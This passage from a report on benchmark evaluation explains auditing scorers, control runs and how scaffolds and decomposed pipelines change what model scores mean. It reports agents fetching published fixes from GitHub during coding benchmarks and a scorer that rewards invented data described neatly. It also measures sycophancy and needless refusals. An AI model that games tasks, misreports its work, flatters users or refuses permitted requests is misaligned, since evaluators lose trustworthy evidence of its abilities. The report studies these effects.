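Text checks can miss work that the software does, because ordinary code may leave no trace in the prompts. Zhang and colleagues address this with BenchAudit, an audit procedure they built alongside their study of ComtradeBench. Its ownership map lists the decisions that affect the outcome, such as the five in ComtradeBench, and shows whether the model or the code makes each one. The evaluator uses the map to check that the model makes every decision the benchmark is meant to measure, and that its choices affect the outcome.

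To attribute a decision to the model or the code, the evaluator finds the point in the code where the decision happens and checks whether a different reply from the model would have changed it. Applying this check to the drug-trial pipeline reveals a third possibility.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How to split the question | Model, in the decomposer |
| Which drug the first worker describes | Software |
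| Which of the trial's results apply to patients over 65 | No one |
| How to apply the "NOT" | Model, in the reducer |
| Which option to choose | Model, in the reducer, partly by guessing |

This item is mainly meant to test whether a model can find the results for the right age group, but no part of the pipeline performs that step.

A model can draft the map from the scaffold's source code. In three runs on Zhang and colleagues' own three scaffolds, a model classified 13 or 14 of 15 decisions correctly, and the decision it repeatedly got wrong was ambiguous. The test was small, and the researchers already knew the correct map for the code. BenchAudit requires a person to confirm the draft. When the evaluator can't inspect the scaffold, BenchAudit records ownership as "not probed", which never counts as a pass. Zhang and colleagues had to use this label for the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard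 (BFCL), which tests whether models write correct calls to software functions.

### Testing the scorer with prepared answers

A pipeline can answer the wrong question and still score well if the scorer looks at the form of the answer. BenchAudit tests for this by giving the benchmark's own scorer a set of prepared submissions: a correct one, an empty one, an invented one, one full of duplicates, and one whose data are correct but whose description contradicts them. If j(x) is the score of submission x, the scorer passes only if

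j(correct) > j(x) + ε

for every x with worse data than the correct submission, where ε is the smallest difference the scorer can register. The contradictory submission tests the reverse, whether the scorer penalises correct data for a bad description.

The original rubric gave these scores on a ComtradeBench task with 25 records. Zhang and colleagues report the last score as a drop of 0.398 from the correct submission's score.

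| Submission | Records | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | All correct | 0.980 |
| Invented, with a consistent description | All false | 0.980 |
| Empty, with a tidy log | None | 0.645 |
| Correct, with a contradictory description | All correct | 0.582 |

So an empty submission scored higher than a perfect set of records with the wrong description. The tie at 0.987 described earlier came from a larger task, with 2,345 records, where the empty submission earned all 15 completeness points and 18 of the 30 correctness points.

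Other benchmarks did much better. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a recording of a successful run scored 1, and the same run scored 0 after the researchers corrupted one database entry. But 5 of 115 retail tasks gave full credit to an agent that did nothing, so a pipeline that lost the whole request would pass them. BFCL's scorer accepted the correct call for all 400 entries tested and rejected every faulty one, although it checks calls against a specification and doesn't run them. The scorer for GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, accepted five correct answers and five reformatted ones, and rejected five invented ones. Of the nine benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues classified, mostly by reading the scorers' code, only ComtradeBench scored purely on form and self-description.

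The probes make no model calls and finish in seconds, once an evaluator has written the 111 to 196 lines of code needed to connect a benchmark. They require a known correct answer. If the scorer is itself a model, as in the tool-use benchmark ToolBench, the probes can't cover it unless the evaluator pays for its calls.

For a multiple-choice item, an evaluator could submit the right letter, a wrong letter, an empty reply and a contradictory reply such as "nausea (A)" when option A is headache. In Gringras's format experiment, the code failed to extract an answer from ten multiple-choice replies, and it scored the five on sycophancy items as safe.

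A pipeline can pass the probes and still be unsound. On the drug-trial item, a scorer that accepts only C works correctly, but it gives the reducer full credit for a lucky guess.

### What the last call leaves unclear

The log is least informative about a reducer that receives both the item and the workers' answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that even when workers answer in isolation, the last call can ignore answers that don't fit its biases. If the reducer's answer contradicts every worker, or includes a fact found only in the passage, it must have used something besides their answers. If it agrees with the workers, the log may not show whether it used their answers. Its written explanation isn't reliable evidence either, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. To test whether the reducer used the workers' answers, the evaluator has to change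 its input and run it again.

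## Finding a changed task by running controls

A control run repeats the same items with one part of the pipeline changed. Evaluators need these runs because a full pipeline differs from direct prompting in several ways at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

### Which runs to compare

| Run | What happens | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | One call receives the whole item | A repeat of the same run | Random variation |
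| Longer reasoning | One call receives the whole item and a request to reason first | Direct prompting | Extra reasoning |
| Whole item to every worker | Each worker answers the whole item and a last call combines the answers | Direct prompting | Making several calls and combining them |
| Full pipeline | Workers receive only their sub-questions | Whole item to every worker | Splitting the item |
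| Missing parts restored | The software adds the passage or the options to each worker's prompt | Full pipeline | The loss of those parts |
| Reducer alone | The reducer gets its usual prompt with blanks for the workers' answers | Full pipeline | The content of the workers' answers |
| One sub-call replaced | A script or a weaker model takes over that call | Full pipeline | How much the score depends on the model in that call |

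These comparisons work only if the runs share the same items, model version, output limit and scoring code.

Suppose an evaluator ran these controls on a set of items like the drug-trial one. As before, the full pipeline would score about 50% if the reducer saw the question and options but not the passage. With blank lists in place of the workers' answers, the reducer would have to guess and would score about 25%. The workers' answers would therefore appear to add 25 percentage points, although no worker had read about the trial. This gain doesn't show that the workers did what the item requires. Adding the passage to their prompts should raise the score well above 50%, which would show that they had needed it.

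Gringras ran DeepSeek V3.2 on the same 50 BBQ items in two map-reduce pipelines. The model lost 4 percentage points in a chain from LangChain, a toolkit for building pipelines, and 28 points in Gringras's own pipeline. Workers see the original question in the LangChain chain but only their sub-questions in Gringras's pipeline. The two pipelines also use different prompts, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. But missing text was probably part of the cause, since in a separate test, putting the answer options back into every worker's prompt recovered 40 to 91% of the map-reduce loss for four of five models.

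Replacing the model in one sub-call with a script or a weaker model shows whether the pipeline's score depends on the model there. If a short script can replace the decomposer without lowering the score, the score is poor evidence that the model can break up a problem. ComtradeBench is the extreme case, since its script replaced every call and scored within a point of the best models. If the score falls with a weaker model, it does depend on that call, but perhaps only because the weaker model is bad at copying or formatting.

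The scoring code can also produce a difference that looks like an effect of the pipeline. On the multiple-choice benchmarks in the main study, Gringras found that the code could not read 0.3% of Opus 4.6's answers under direct prompting and 5.7% under map-reduce. Opus loses 14.7 pp if these answers count as wrong and 10.7 pp if they are left out. For DeepSeek, leaving out unreadable answers increases the loss from 23.1 to 25.0 pp. Evaluators should report both figures, because the two runs no longer cover exactly the same items once unreadable answers are left out.

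### Longer reasoning in one call

A pipeline might change the score simply because the model writes more before it answers. Gringras tested this by comparing a direct prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt on five models and 200 items: 100 from TruthfulQA, 50 from BBQ and 50 factual questions about AI. The chain-of-thought prompt kept the same system prompt, answer options and answer format, and added only an opening that encouraged the model to reason.

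| Model | Change with chain of thought | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +5.5 pp | −10.0 pp |
| Opus 4.6 | +2.5 pp | −13.5 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.2 pp | −5.5 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.4 pp | −13.0 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.4 pp | −30.0 pp |

Longer reasoning left these scores almost unchanged or raised them slightly. If it had caused the map-reduce losses, it should have lowered these scores too, so the cause must be something else in the pipeline, such as the missing options or the added instructions. GPT-5.2 is a weaker test of this than the other models because it is a reasoning model and may have reasoned at length under direct prompting as well.

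The two columns come from separate runs, each with its own direct baseline. The chain-of-thought comparison also leaves out unreadable answers, up to 8 of the 200 in each condition, while the map-reduce comparison covers all 200 items. These differences can't explain a loss as large as DeepSeek's, but they make the comparison less certain for Llama 4, whose two changes are only 6.7 pp apart.

### Items that change verdict

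To find gains and losses that offset each other in the average, an evaluator has to compare the two verdicts on each item. Let w be the share of items that worsen and i the share that improve. Then

gross flip rate = w + i,  net change in accuracy = i − w.

On the 500 factual questions about AI, Gringras found that map-reduce changed the verdict in 30.9% of cases across six models, the highest rate for any benchmark in that comparison. The net change was only −0.8 pp. Solving w + i = 30.9 and i − w = −0.8 gives w = 15.85 and i = 15.05, so about 15.9% of the answers worsened and 15.1% improved. That is roughly 475 answers lost and 450 gained out of 3,000. (The sign is uncertain, because a figure in the study defines the net change as worsened minus improved. On that definition the two shares swap.)

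The average also doesn't show how the models differed. Opus 4.6 rose from 49.2% to 60.0% on these questions, so the other five models must have lost between 1 and 3 percentage points on average, depending on whether the average across all six rose or fell.

The high flip rate is partly due to the format. These questions have only two options, so when a model changes its answer, the verdict (correct or incorrect) nearly always changes too. With four options, a model can switch from one wrong answer to another, which a count of changed verdicts misses. An evaluator should therefore count changed answers as well.

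Flips don't prove that the task has changed, because two runs of the same prompt can also disagree. Repeating the direct prompting run measures how often that happens. If two direct runs differed on 5% of items and the pipeline differed from direct prompting on 31%, random variation probably wouldn't explain most of the flips.

### Models that move in opposite directions

Sycophancy is the clearest case in which an average over models hides the individual models' results. The table shows the percentage of items in the main study on which each model resisted the user's opinion.

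| Model | Direct prompting | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 pp |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 pp |

The pipeline narrowed the gap between the best and worst model from 38.0 to 16.0 pp and moved Opus from first place to third, although the bottom row alone suggests it had no effect. Of the 2,473 model-item pairs that Gringras could compare, 336 changed from agreeing with the user to resisting and 330 changed the other way. So 26.9% of the verdicts changed, but the net gain in resistance was only 0.24 pp.

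Averaging over different kinds of item can mislead in the same way. One benchmark in the study combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses the right requests. It has 375 prompts that a model should answer and 125 that it should refuse, so a pipeline that makes models refuse less often can raise the score without improving their judgment. Map-reduce raised the score by 8.4 pp. GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's rate of refusing unsafe prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

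These figures come from safety benchmarks, and the effects on capability benchmarks could be much larger or smaller.

### Showing that two conditions are equivalent

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two conditions are equivalent, since the sample may be too small to detect a real difference. In Gringras's format experiment, moving from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed accuracy on factual questions about AI by −1.0 percentage points, which was not significant. But there were only ten such questions, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −16 to +15 points, so the data are consistent with no effect or a large effect in either direction.

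An equivalence test requires evidence that the conditions are alike. The evaluator first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the true difference is −Δ or lower, and that it is +Δ or higher. The evaluator can reject both at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

Gringras set Δ at 2 pp, judging that a smaller difference would be unlikely to affect a decision about deployment. For the critic scaffold, the 90% interval ran from −1.37 to −0.28 pp. The interval excludes zero, so the critic had a statistically significant effect, but it also lies inside the margin, so the effect was too small to matter by this standard. Map-reduce changed the sycophancy score by +0.4 pp, which was not significant but did not pass the equivalence test either.

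The critic scaffold's result holds for the average of four benchmarks, but when each benchmark was tested separately, the scaffold was equivalent to direct prompting only on XSTest and OR-Bench. The same margin also allows a larger relative increase in errors when the starting score is higher. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the errors, while a fall from 70% to 68% increases them by about 7%.

The number of items needed depends on how many of them flip. If f is the gross flip rate and the true net change is zero, the net change measured over n items has a standard error of about √(f/n). For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, the evaluator then needs

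n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² f/Δ² ≈ 8.57 f/Δ².

| Gross flip rate | Items needed, Δ = 2 pp | Items needed, Δ = 5 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,070 | 170 |
| 15% | 3,210 | 510 |
| 31% | 6,640 | 1,060 |

The formula treats the items as independent, but six models answering the same 500 questions provide less information than 3,000 separate questions would. Even if we ignore this, the factual questions about AI fail the test, because a net change of −0.8 pp with a flip rate of 30.9% gives a 90% interval of about −2.5 to +0.9 pp.

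Many benchmarks are too small for a 2 pp margin. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the flip rate would have to be below 1%, or fewer than two questions. Samples of this size can still reveal large losses, but even 500 items are usually too few to rule out small ones. Gringras calculated that 500 items in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5.8 pp from a starting score of 90%, treating the conditions as separate samples.

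### When two ways of asking disagree

Disagreement on an individual item can be a sign that something went wrong there. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested this on multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. They gave 1,433 questions from six benchmarks to nine models, without documents or a search tool, and compared three ways of prompting:

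- **Direct:** the model answers the question in one call.
- **Assistive:** the model receives a full list of sub-questions and answers them all in one call.
- **Incremental:** each sub-question goes to a separate call, with earlier answers filled in but without the original question.

The last two use the same decomposition, which the researchers checked by hand. They call all three "task-equivalent", reasoning that a model that answers every sub-question correctly must also answer the original question correctly.

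Decomposition helped weaker models the most. On the Bamboogle benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 31.7% with direct prompting to 58.5% with assistive and 61.0% with incremental prompting. Assistive prompting achieved most of this gain in a single call, so its plan and worked examples probably mattered more than the separate calls. The strongest models gained little or scored lower. GPT-5.1 fell from 53.9% to 46.1% on the MuSiQue benchmark when it answered one sub-question at a time.

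Madhwal and colleagues found that disagreement between a model's answers predicted errors. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1's direct and incremental answers agreed on 59.7% of questions. Their figures imply that its direct answer was right about 69% of the time when the two agreed and about 32% of the time when they didn't. They argue that a model consistently recalls what it knows, but guesses differently each time when it doesn't know. In support, both the direct and the assistive answer were wrong in 67% of the disagreements they summarise for the strongest models. They propose that a model reply "I don't know" when its answers conflict.

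But the three versions don't give the model exactly the same task. With direct prompting, the model has to work out the steps itself, while the other two versions supply a verified plan, as the Hanoi pipeline supplied a strategy. Even a verified plan can change the question. In the paper's example, the question is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The last sub-question asks for the northernmost city among the capitals, so a model that answered every sub-question correctly would return a city instead of a country. Whether or not a scorer accepted the city, the disagreement wouldn't be evidence about what the model knows.

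A disagreement can therefore come from missing knowledge, random variation or a changed task. Repeat runs help to separate them. Let d(X, Y) be the probability that an answer from condition X differs from an answer from condition Y, and d(X, X) the probability that two runs of X differ from each other. The disagreement beyond what random variation produces is

E = d(X, Y) − ½[d(X, X) + d(Y, Y)].

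If a model answers A half the time and B half the time in both conditions, all three probabilities are 0.5 and E is 0. If it always answers A in one condition and always B in the other, d(X, Y) is 1, the other two probabilities are 0, and E is 1. For a single question, E equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two conditions' answer probabilities, so it is zero only when the model gives each answer as often in one condition as in the other.

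A positive E shows that the conditions elicit different answers, but not why. To find out why, the evaluator restores what the separate calls were missing, here the original question, and runs the calls again.

| Explanation | Repeat runs | Restoring the missing text |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Answers vary in both conditions and are rarely right | Little change |
| Random variation | Answers vary in both conditions but are often right | Little change |
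| Changed task | Answers are stable in each condition but differ between them | The difference shrinks |

Real cases won't always fit one row. A model that lacks a fact may guess differently under different prompts. This looks like a changed task, but restoring the text makes no difference, while supplying the missing fact would help.

The repeat runs also need to sample with some randomness. Madhwal and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, for every model except GPT-5.1. Repeating those runs would give nearly identical answers even when another answer was almost as likely. A slight rewording could then change the answer, so the evaluator should also include a direct prompt with the same content in different words.

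The researchers compared their method, which checks for conflicting answers across ways of prompting, with repeated sampling. For repeated sampling, they collected seven direct answers to each question and counted the question as unreliable if no answer appeared at least four times. Repeated sampling missed far more errors, which suggests that many wrong answers were stable under direct prompting and changed only when the question was split. The comparison is uneven, though, because their method flagged a question after a single conflicting answer, while repeated sampling allowed up to three.

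### Supplying the intermediate answers

Another kind of control gives the model correct intermediate answers until it succeeds. In *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026), a stronger "teacher" model splits an item into K steps and answers each one. The teacher then writes K − 1 new versions of the item. The first includes the answer to the first step, the second includes the answers to the first two, and so on, but none includes the answer to the last step. The model under test tries these versions only for items it first got wrong.

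Let k be the smallest number of supplied answers with which the model gets an item right. It is 0 if the model solves the item unaided and −1 if the model fails even with all the answers supplied. In a problem from GSM8K, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. Suppose a model fails this problem, fails again when told that she uses seven eggs, but succeeds when also told that nine are left to sell. Then k = 2, and the model has trouble with the subtraction, at least when it also has a multiplication to do.

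An and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all far smaller than today's leading models. On a benchmark of date and time calculations, Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B had nearly equal scores, 31.84% and 32.46%. But on one type of scheduling problem, Qwen failed 23.07% of the items even with all the supplied answers, compared with 7.69% for Granite. The method thus reveals differences between models that don't show in the total score, much as item flips reveal differences between conditions.

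Supplying answers also rewrites the item, so the researchers ran a control for the rewriting. They took items that three of the models had failed at first and then solved with help, and replaced the supplied values with placeholders. The models solved only 7.6 to 14.4% of these versions, so most of the help came from the values. Those values are information, and each one removes a step from the problem, although the researchers present this result as evidence that the effect isn't information leakage. Solving an item with the values shows where the model needed help, as An and colleagues themselves stress, not that it has become more capable.

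Some of the successes are probably luck. The placeholder versions had an average success rate of about 12%, and a model gets several attempts at each failed item. If three independent attempts each had a 12% chance of success from the rewording alone, at least one would succeed about 32% of the time. The weak points found also depend on how the teacher splits the item. With a different teacher, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common weak points stayed the same.

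The researchers also checked whether the steps preserved enough of the item. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the steps and their answers, without the original question, and asked for the final answer. This setup closely resembles a reducer that never sees the item. Claude answered 99.1% of the date and time problems correctly, 99.3% of a set of hard mathematics problems and 87.5% of the GSM8K problems. The failures on one in eight GSM8K problems suggest that some splits lost information, even though these were arithmetic word problems and the teacher had already solved every version.

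An evaluator can apply the same idea to a pipeline by replacing the workers' answers with correct ones, one at a time. If correcting one worker's answer makes the final answer right, that worker's error caused the failure. If the final answer stays wrong when every sub-question has a correct answer, either the reducer failed or the sub-questions don't provide enough information to answer the item. In the drug-trial example, the reducer would still have to choose between headache and nausea even if both lists were perfect. A stronger reducer would do no better with the same lists, which would suggest that the sub-questions are the cause.

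### False alarms and missed changes

A higher score under a pipeline may reflect better elicitation, meaning that the prompts bring out an ability the model already had. The reasoning prompt raised Gemini's score by 5.5 pp without changing the question or options, so there is little reason to call that a changed task. Qwen2.5-72B's gain of 26.8 pp from a ready-made plan is harder to classify. The plan is better elicitation if the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge of facts, but outside help if it is meant to measure whether a model can work out which facts it needs.

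Running many controls also produces some differences by chance. At the 5% level, about one comparison in twenty will look significant when nothing has changed. Gringras made 18 comparisons between scaffolds and direct prompting on the factual questions about AI, and only Opus's gain under map-reduce remained significant after correction for the number of tests. An evaluator who finds one surprising difference among many should repeat that comparison on new items.

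Agreement between conditions is also weak evidence that the answers are correct. On CRAG, another of the multi-hop benchmarks, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer across conditions, and disagreement between its direct and assistive answers caught only about 40% of its errors.

Equal scores also do not show that two conditions set the same task. Llama 4's combined score on the study's three multiple-choice benchmarks fell by only 1.0 pp under map-reduce, but its sycophancy score rose by 18.8 pp, so its accuracy on the BBQ and TruthfulQA items must have fallen by about 7 pp. Even if the verdicts were identical on every item, the tasks could still differ, because the reducer may not have used the workers' outputs. Running the reducer alone would reveal this.

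## What claim a pipeline score can support

Controls can show that a pipeline changed the task on one set of items, but readers of benchmark scores usually want a broader conclusion, such as which of two models is better. If scaffolds rarely changed scores or rankings, a pipeline's score could be used in place of the model's own. Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter, and most of their evidence comes from agents that write code, browse the web or do office work.

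### Evidence that the scaffold matters a great deal

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice between about equally capable models does. One of its examples is SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a difference of 9.5 percentage points. In the standardized scaffold, the six leading models, including Opus 4.5, were only 4.9 points apart.

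These figures come from a company's leaderboard, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken, which makes every score on it harder to interpret but doesn't explain why one scaffold did better than the other.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated whether two scaffolds would rank the same models in the same order. They analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks and split the variation in success into parts. Let V_M be the variance from differences between models that persist across scaffolds, and V_MA the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. With many tasks, their inter-scaffold reliability approaches

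V_M / (V_M + V_MA).

It is near 1 if the models rank in the same order in every scaffold, and near 0 if their order depends mostly on the scaffold. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't lower it.

The estimates ran from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, a set of scientific programming tasks. At 0.151, the fit between model and scaffold contributes about 5.6 times as much variance as lasting differences between models. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability of Online-Mind2Web's model ranking would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

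The main weakness is that each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the scaffold's effect there could be anywhere from moderate to overwhelming.

### Evidence that the model matters more

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in a shared scaffold and in its own developer's scaffold. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found a range of 0.451 between the best and worst models and 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds, a ratio of 5.2. (The ratio comes from this full evaluation, not from Harbor-Index, the 82-task benchmark that the project also produced.)

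The scaffold range of 0.087 (8.7 percentage points) is close to the 9.5-point gap on SWE-bench Pro. The two sides therefore disagree more about which models to compare than about how much scaffolds affect scores. The Harbor models range from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their argument to models of similar strength.

Liu and Han (2026) raise a more direct challenge in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, pointing out that a score also changes when the same setup is rerun. They ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when switching scaffolds and when rerunning the same one.

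On a larger set of 445 tasks, they compared each pair of scaffolds using four models. They ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single tool, differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

The exceptions were large and went in both directions. One Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue replies that had hit the output limit. One DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. With 45 tasks, though, an evaluator would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

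### Why the studies disagree

A range depends on its extremes, as the results of *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) show. The study tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, with one run of each combination. Three closely related models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, were 2.3 to 5.3 points apart within any one scaffold, while each varied by 5.0 to 6.6 points across scaffolds, so by these figures the scaffold matters more than the choice among the three models.

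Either of two changes to the comparison would reverse the conclusion. Adding the much weaker Gemma-4-31B widens the range between models in Claude Code from 3.1 to 12.6 points. Leaving out Nanobot, the weakest scaffold for all three GPT models, narrows those models' ranges across scaffolds to between 2.6 and 3.3 points.

The largest gaps tend to occur when a scaffold suits the task or model poorly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when a general-purpose scaffold replaced one built for software. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Mature products differ much less on the tasks they were built for.

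Another question is whether a scaffold affects all models alike. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, assume that it does. In their model, the log-odds of success are

θ_m + θ_s − β_j,

where θ_m is the ability of the language model, θ_s the contribution of the scaffold and β_j the difficulty of the task. They use it to predict how untested combinations of model and scaffold will perform on coding tasks. If it held exactly, no scaffold would ever change which of two models was more likely to succeed.

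A decomposed pipeline can badly violate this assumption. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score and raised Llama 4's, and a single value of θ_s can't account for both changes.

### How 0.5% of the variance can include a 7.3-point loss

Gringras reports that the scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The scaffold's share can be this small even though map-reduce lowers scores by an average of 7.3 percentage points, because each outcome is a single pass or fail, and these outcomes vary a great deal from item to item under any scaffold.

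The average pass rates were 75.9% for direct prompting, 75.1% for ReAct (a loop of reasoning and tool calls), 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Treating the four groups as equal in size gives a mean of 73.65%. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome with pass rate p is p(1 − p), so the total is

0.7365 × 0.2635 ≈ 0.194.

The four rates lie 2.25, 1.45, 1.35 and 5.05 points from the mean, so the variance between them is

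(0.0225² + 0.0145² + 0.0135² + 0.0505²) / 4 ≈ 0.00086.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.44%, close to the reported share.

Scaffold choice explains little of the variance partly because two of the three scaffolds barely changed the average. But even if the study had included only direct prompting and map-reduce, in equal numbers, scaffold choice would have explained just 0.66%. At the same overall pass rate, two equal groups would need pass rates about 35 percentage points apart to explain 15.1% of the variance.

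A share of variance is therefore a poor guide to practical importance. A loss of 7.3 points means about one more failure in every 14 items. The calculation also averages over models, which hides how much they differ. Across the benchmarks each model took, the change under map-reduce ranged from −15.5 points for Opus 4.6 to +0.9 for Llama 4.

Of these studies, only Gringras's isolates a pipeline that splits an item into sub-questions, and mainly on safety benchmarks. The others compare whole scaffolds, which differ in prompts, tools and memory at once, so the SWE-bench Pro gap doesn't show that decomposition is harmful. The small differences between the scaffolds that Liu and Han tested don't show that it is harmless either, because those scaffolds manage a running conversation about the whole task.

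### Four claims a score can support

The effect of a scaffold varies so much that an evaluator has to establish what a score means case by case. Zhang and colleagues, who audited ComtradeBench, set out four claims a score can support and the conditions for each.

| Claim | When the audit permits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | The scorer separates good work from bad, the model makes every decision the benchmark is meant to measure, and the runs can be reproduced exactly | ComtradeBench after its repairs, within limits such as output length |
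| Performance of the model and scaffold together | The scorer separates good work from bad, but the model doesn't control all those decisions | τ-bench |
| Self-report compliance | The scorer grades the form of the work or the agent's description of it | ComtradeBench as published |
| Specification compliance | The scorer checks answers against a specification, and nobody has examined the scaffold | Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) |

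"Self-report compliance" means that the agent produced a tidy and consistent account of its work, whether or not the work was right.

Exact reproduction is a strict condition for claims about a model. Evaluators can't fix the randomness of replies from some commercial models, including two in the ComtradeBench study. For these models, repeating the runs and reporting the spread would be a more practical standard.

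#### τ-bench

The scorer for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, checks the final state of a database, and it passed the tests with prepared answers described earlier. The benchmark comes with four scaffolds, whose differences a user might not notice. One ends the attempt if the model writes a badly formed tool call, while another lets the attempt continue. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in all four scaffolds on the same 15 retail tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed.

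| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in the Act scaffold and comes last in ReAct. Its highest and lowest scores differ by 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a τ-bench score describes a model and scaffold together.

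The evidence that scaffolds change how the models rank is weak. Sonnet's tool-calling score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 when the run was repeated with nothing changed, an increase half as large as GPT-4o's whole range of scores. None of the tested differences between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant.

Their conclusion still holds because it doesn't depend on the reordering. To claim model capability, an evaluator must show that the model makes the relevant decisions, and nobody has shown this for τ-bench. If the scaffold differences turned out to be noise, the audit's entry for this condition would change from "fail" to "not probed", but an evaluator couldn't make the claim with either entry.

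#### BFCL

BFCL's scorer compares each function call with a specification and doesn't run it. Suppose the task is to look up the weather in Lisbon in degrees Celsius. A call with the right function name, city and unit passes. The score supports the claim that the system writes valid calls, but not the claim that the calls would work or that an agent could use the results.

Zhang and colleagues also couldn't inspect how the benchmark's scaffold produces the calls. If the scaffold repaired malformed calls before scoring, the repairs would raise the model's score. They therefore accept a claim that the calls comply with the specification, but no claim about whether the model or the scaffold made them comply.

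#### What the four claims leave out

These conditions were designed for agents, and they don't cover whether each call in a decomposed pipeline received the information it needed. In the drug-trial pipeline, for example, the scorer is sound, but no call finds the results for the right age group. The audit therefore shows that the score can support a claim about the system but not about the model.

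The pipeline's score of about 50% correctly measures how often it picks the right option, but doesn't show that it can answer half of all questions about trial reports. Because the pipeline never consults the trial, it would do far worse without answer options to eliminate. Anyone making a claim about a system must therefore also state which kinds of question the claim covers.

### Accommodation or modification

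In its slides, the American Educational Research Association distinguishes accommodations, which keep the construct, from modifications, which change it. This distinction is also useful for judging individual changes to a pipeline.

| Change made by the pipeline | Accommodation if the benchmark measures | Modification if it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A second call extracts the final answer | Mathematical reasoning | Following a required answer format |
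| An interpreter does the arithmetic | Choosing the right formula | Calculation |
| The software keeps the model's reasoning between moves | Learning an unfamiliar game | Writing notes that another player could use |
| The prompt supplies a plan | Recall of facts | Working out which facts are needed |

The middle column gives the intended effect of each change, so the evaluator still has to check that this is its only effect. For the extraction call, the evaluator can usually check this by reading the model's working on the items that changed from wrong to right.

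Giving a model tools can unintentionally change what a benchmark measures. When Liu and Han first ran their coding agents with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Finding the published repair is a different task from writing one, even though looking things up is a normal part of programming. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

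The analogy with human testing is limited. A school gives a candidate extra help because of a known barrier, such as blindness, that is unrelated to the subject. Developers usually add a pipeline step because it raises the score, and they may not know which difficulty it removes. The evaluator has to identify that difficulty before deciding whether the benchmark was meant to test it.

### "People use pipelines, so test pipelines"

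One could reasonably object that direct prompting is the artificial condition, because customers buy coding assistants and research tools, not isolated model calls. On this view, a pipeline score should be a better guide to the performance customers will get.

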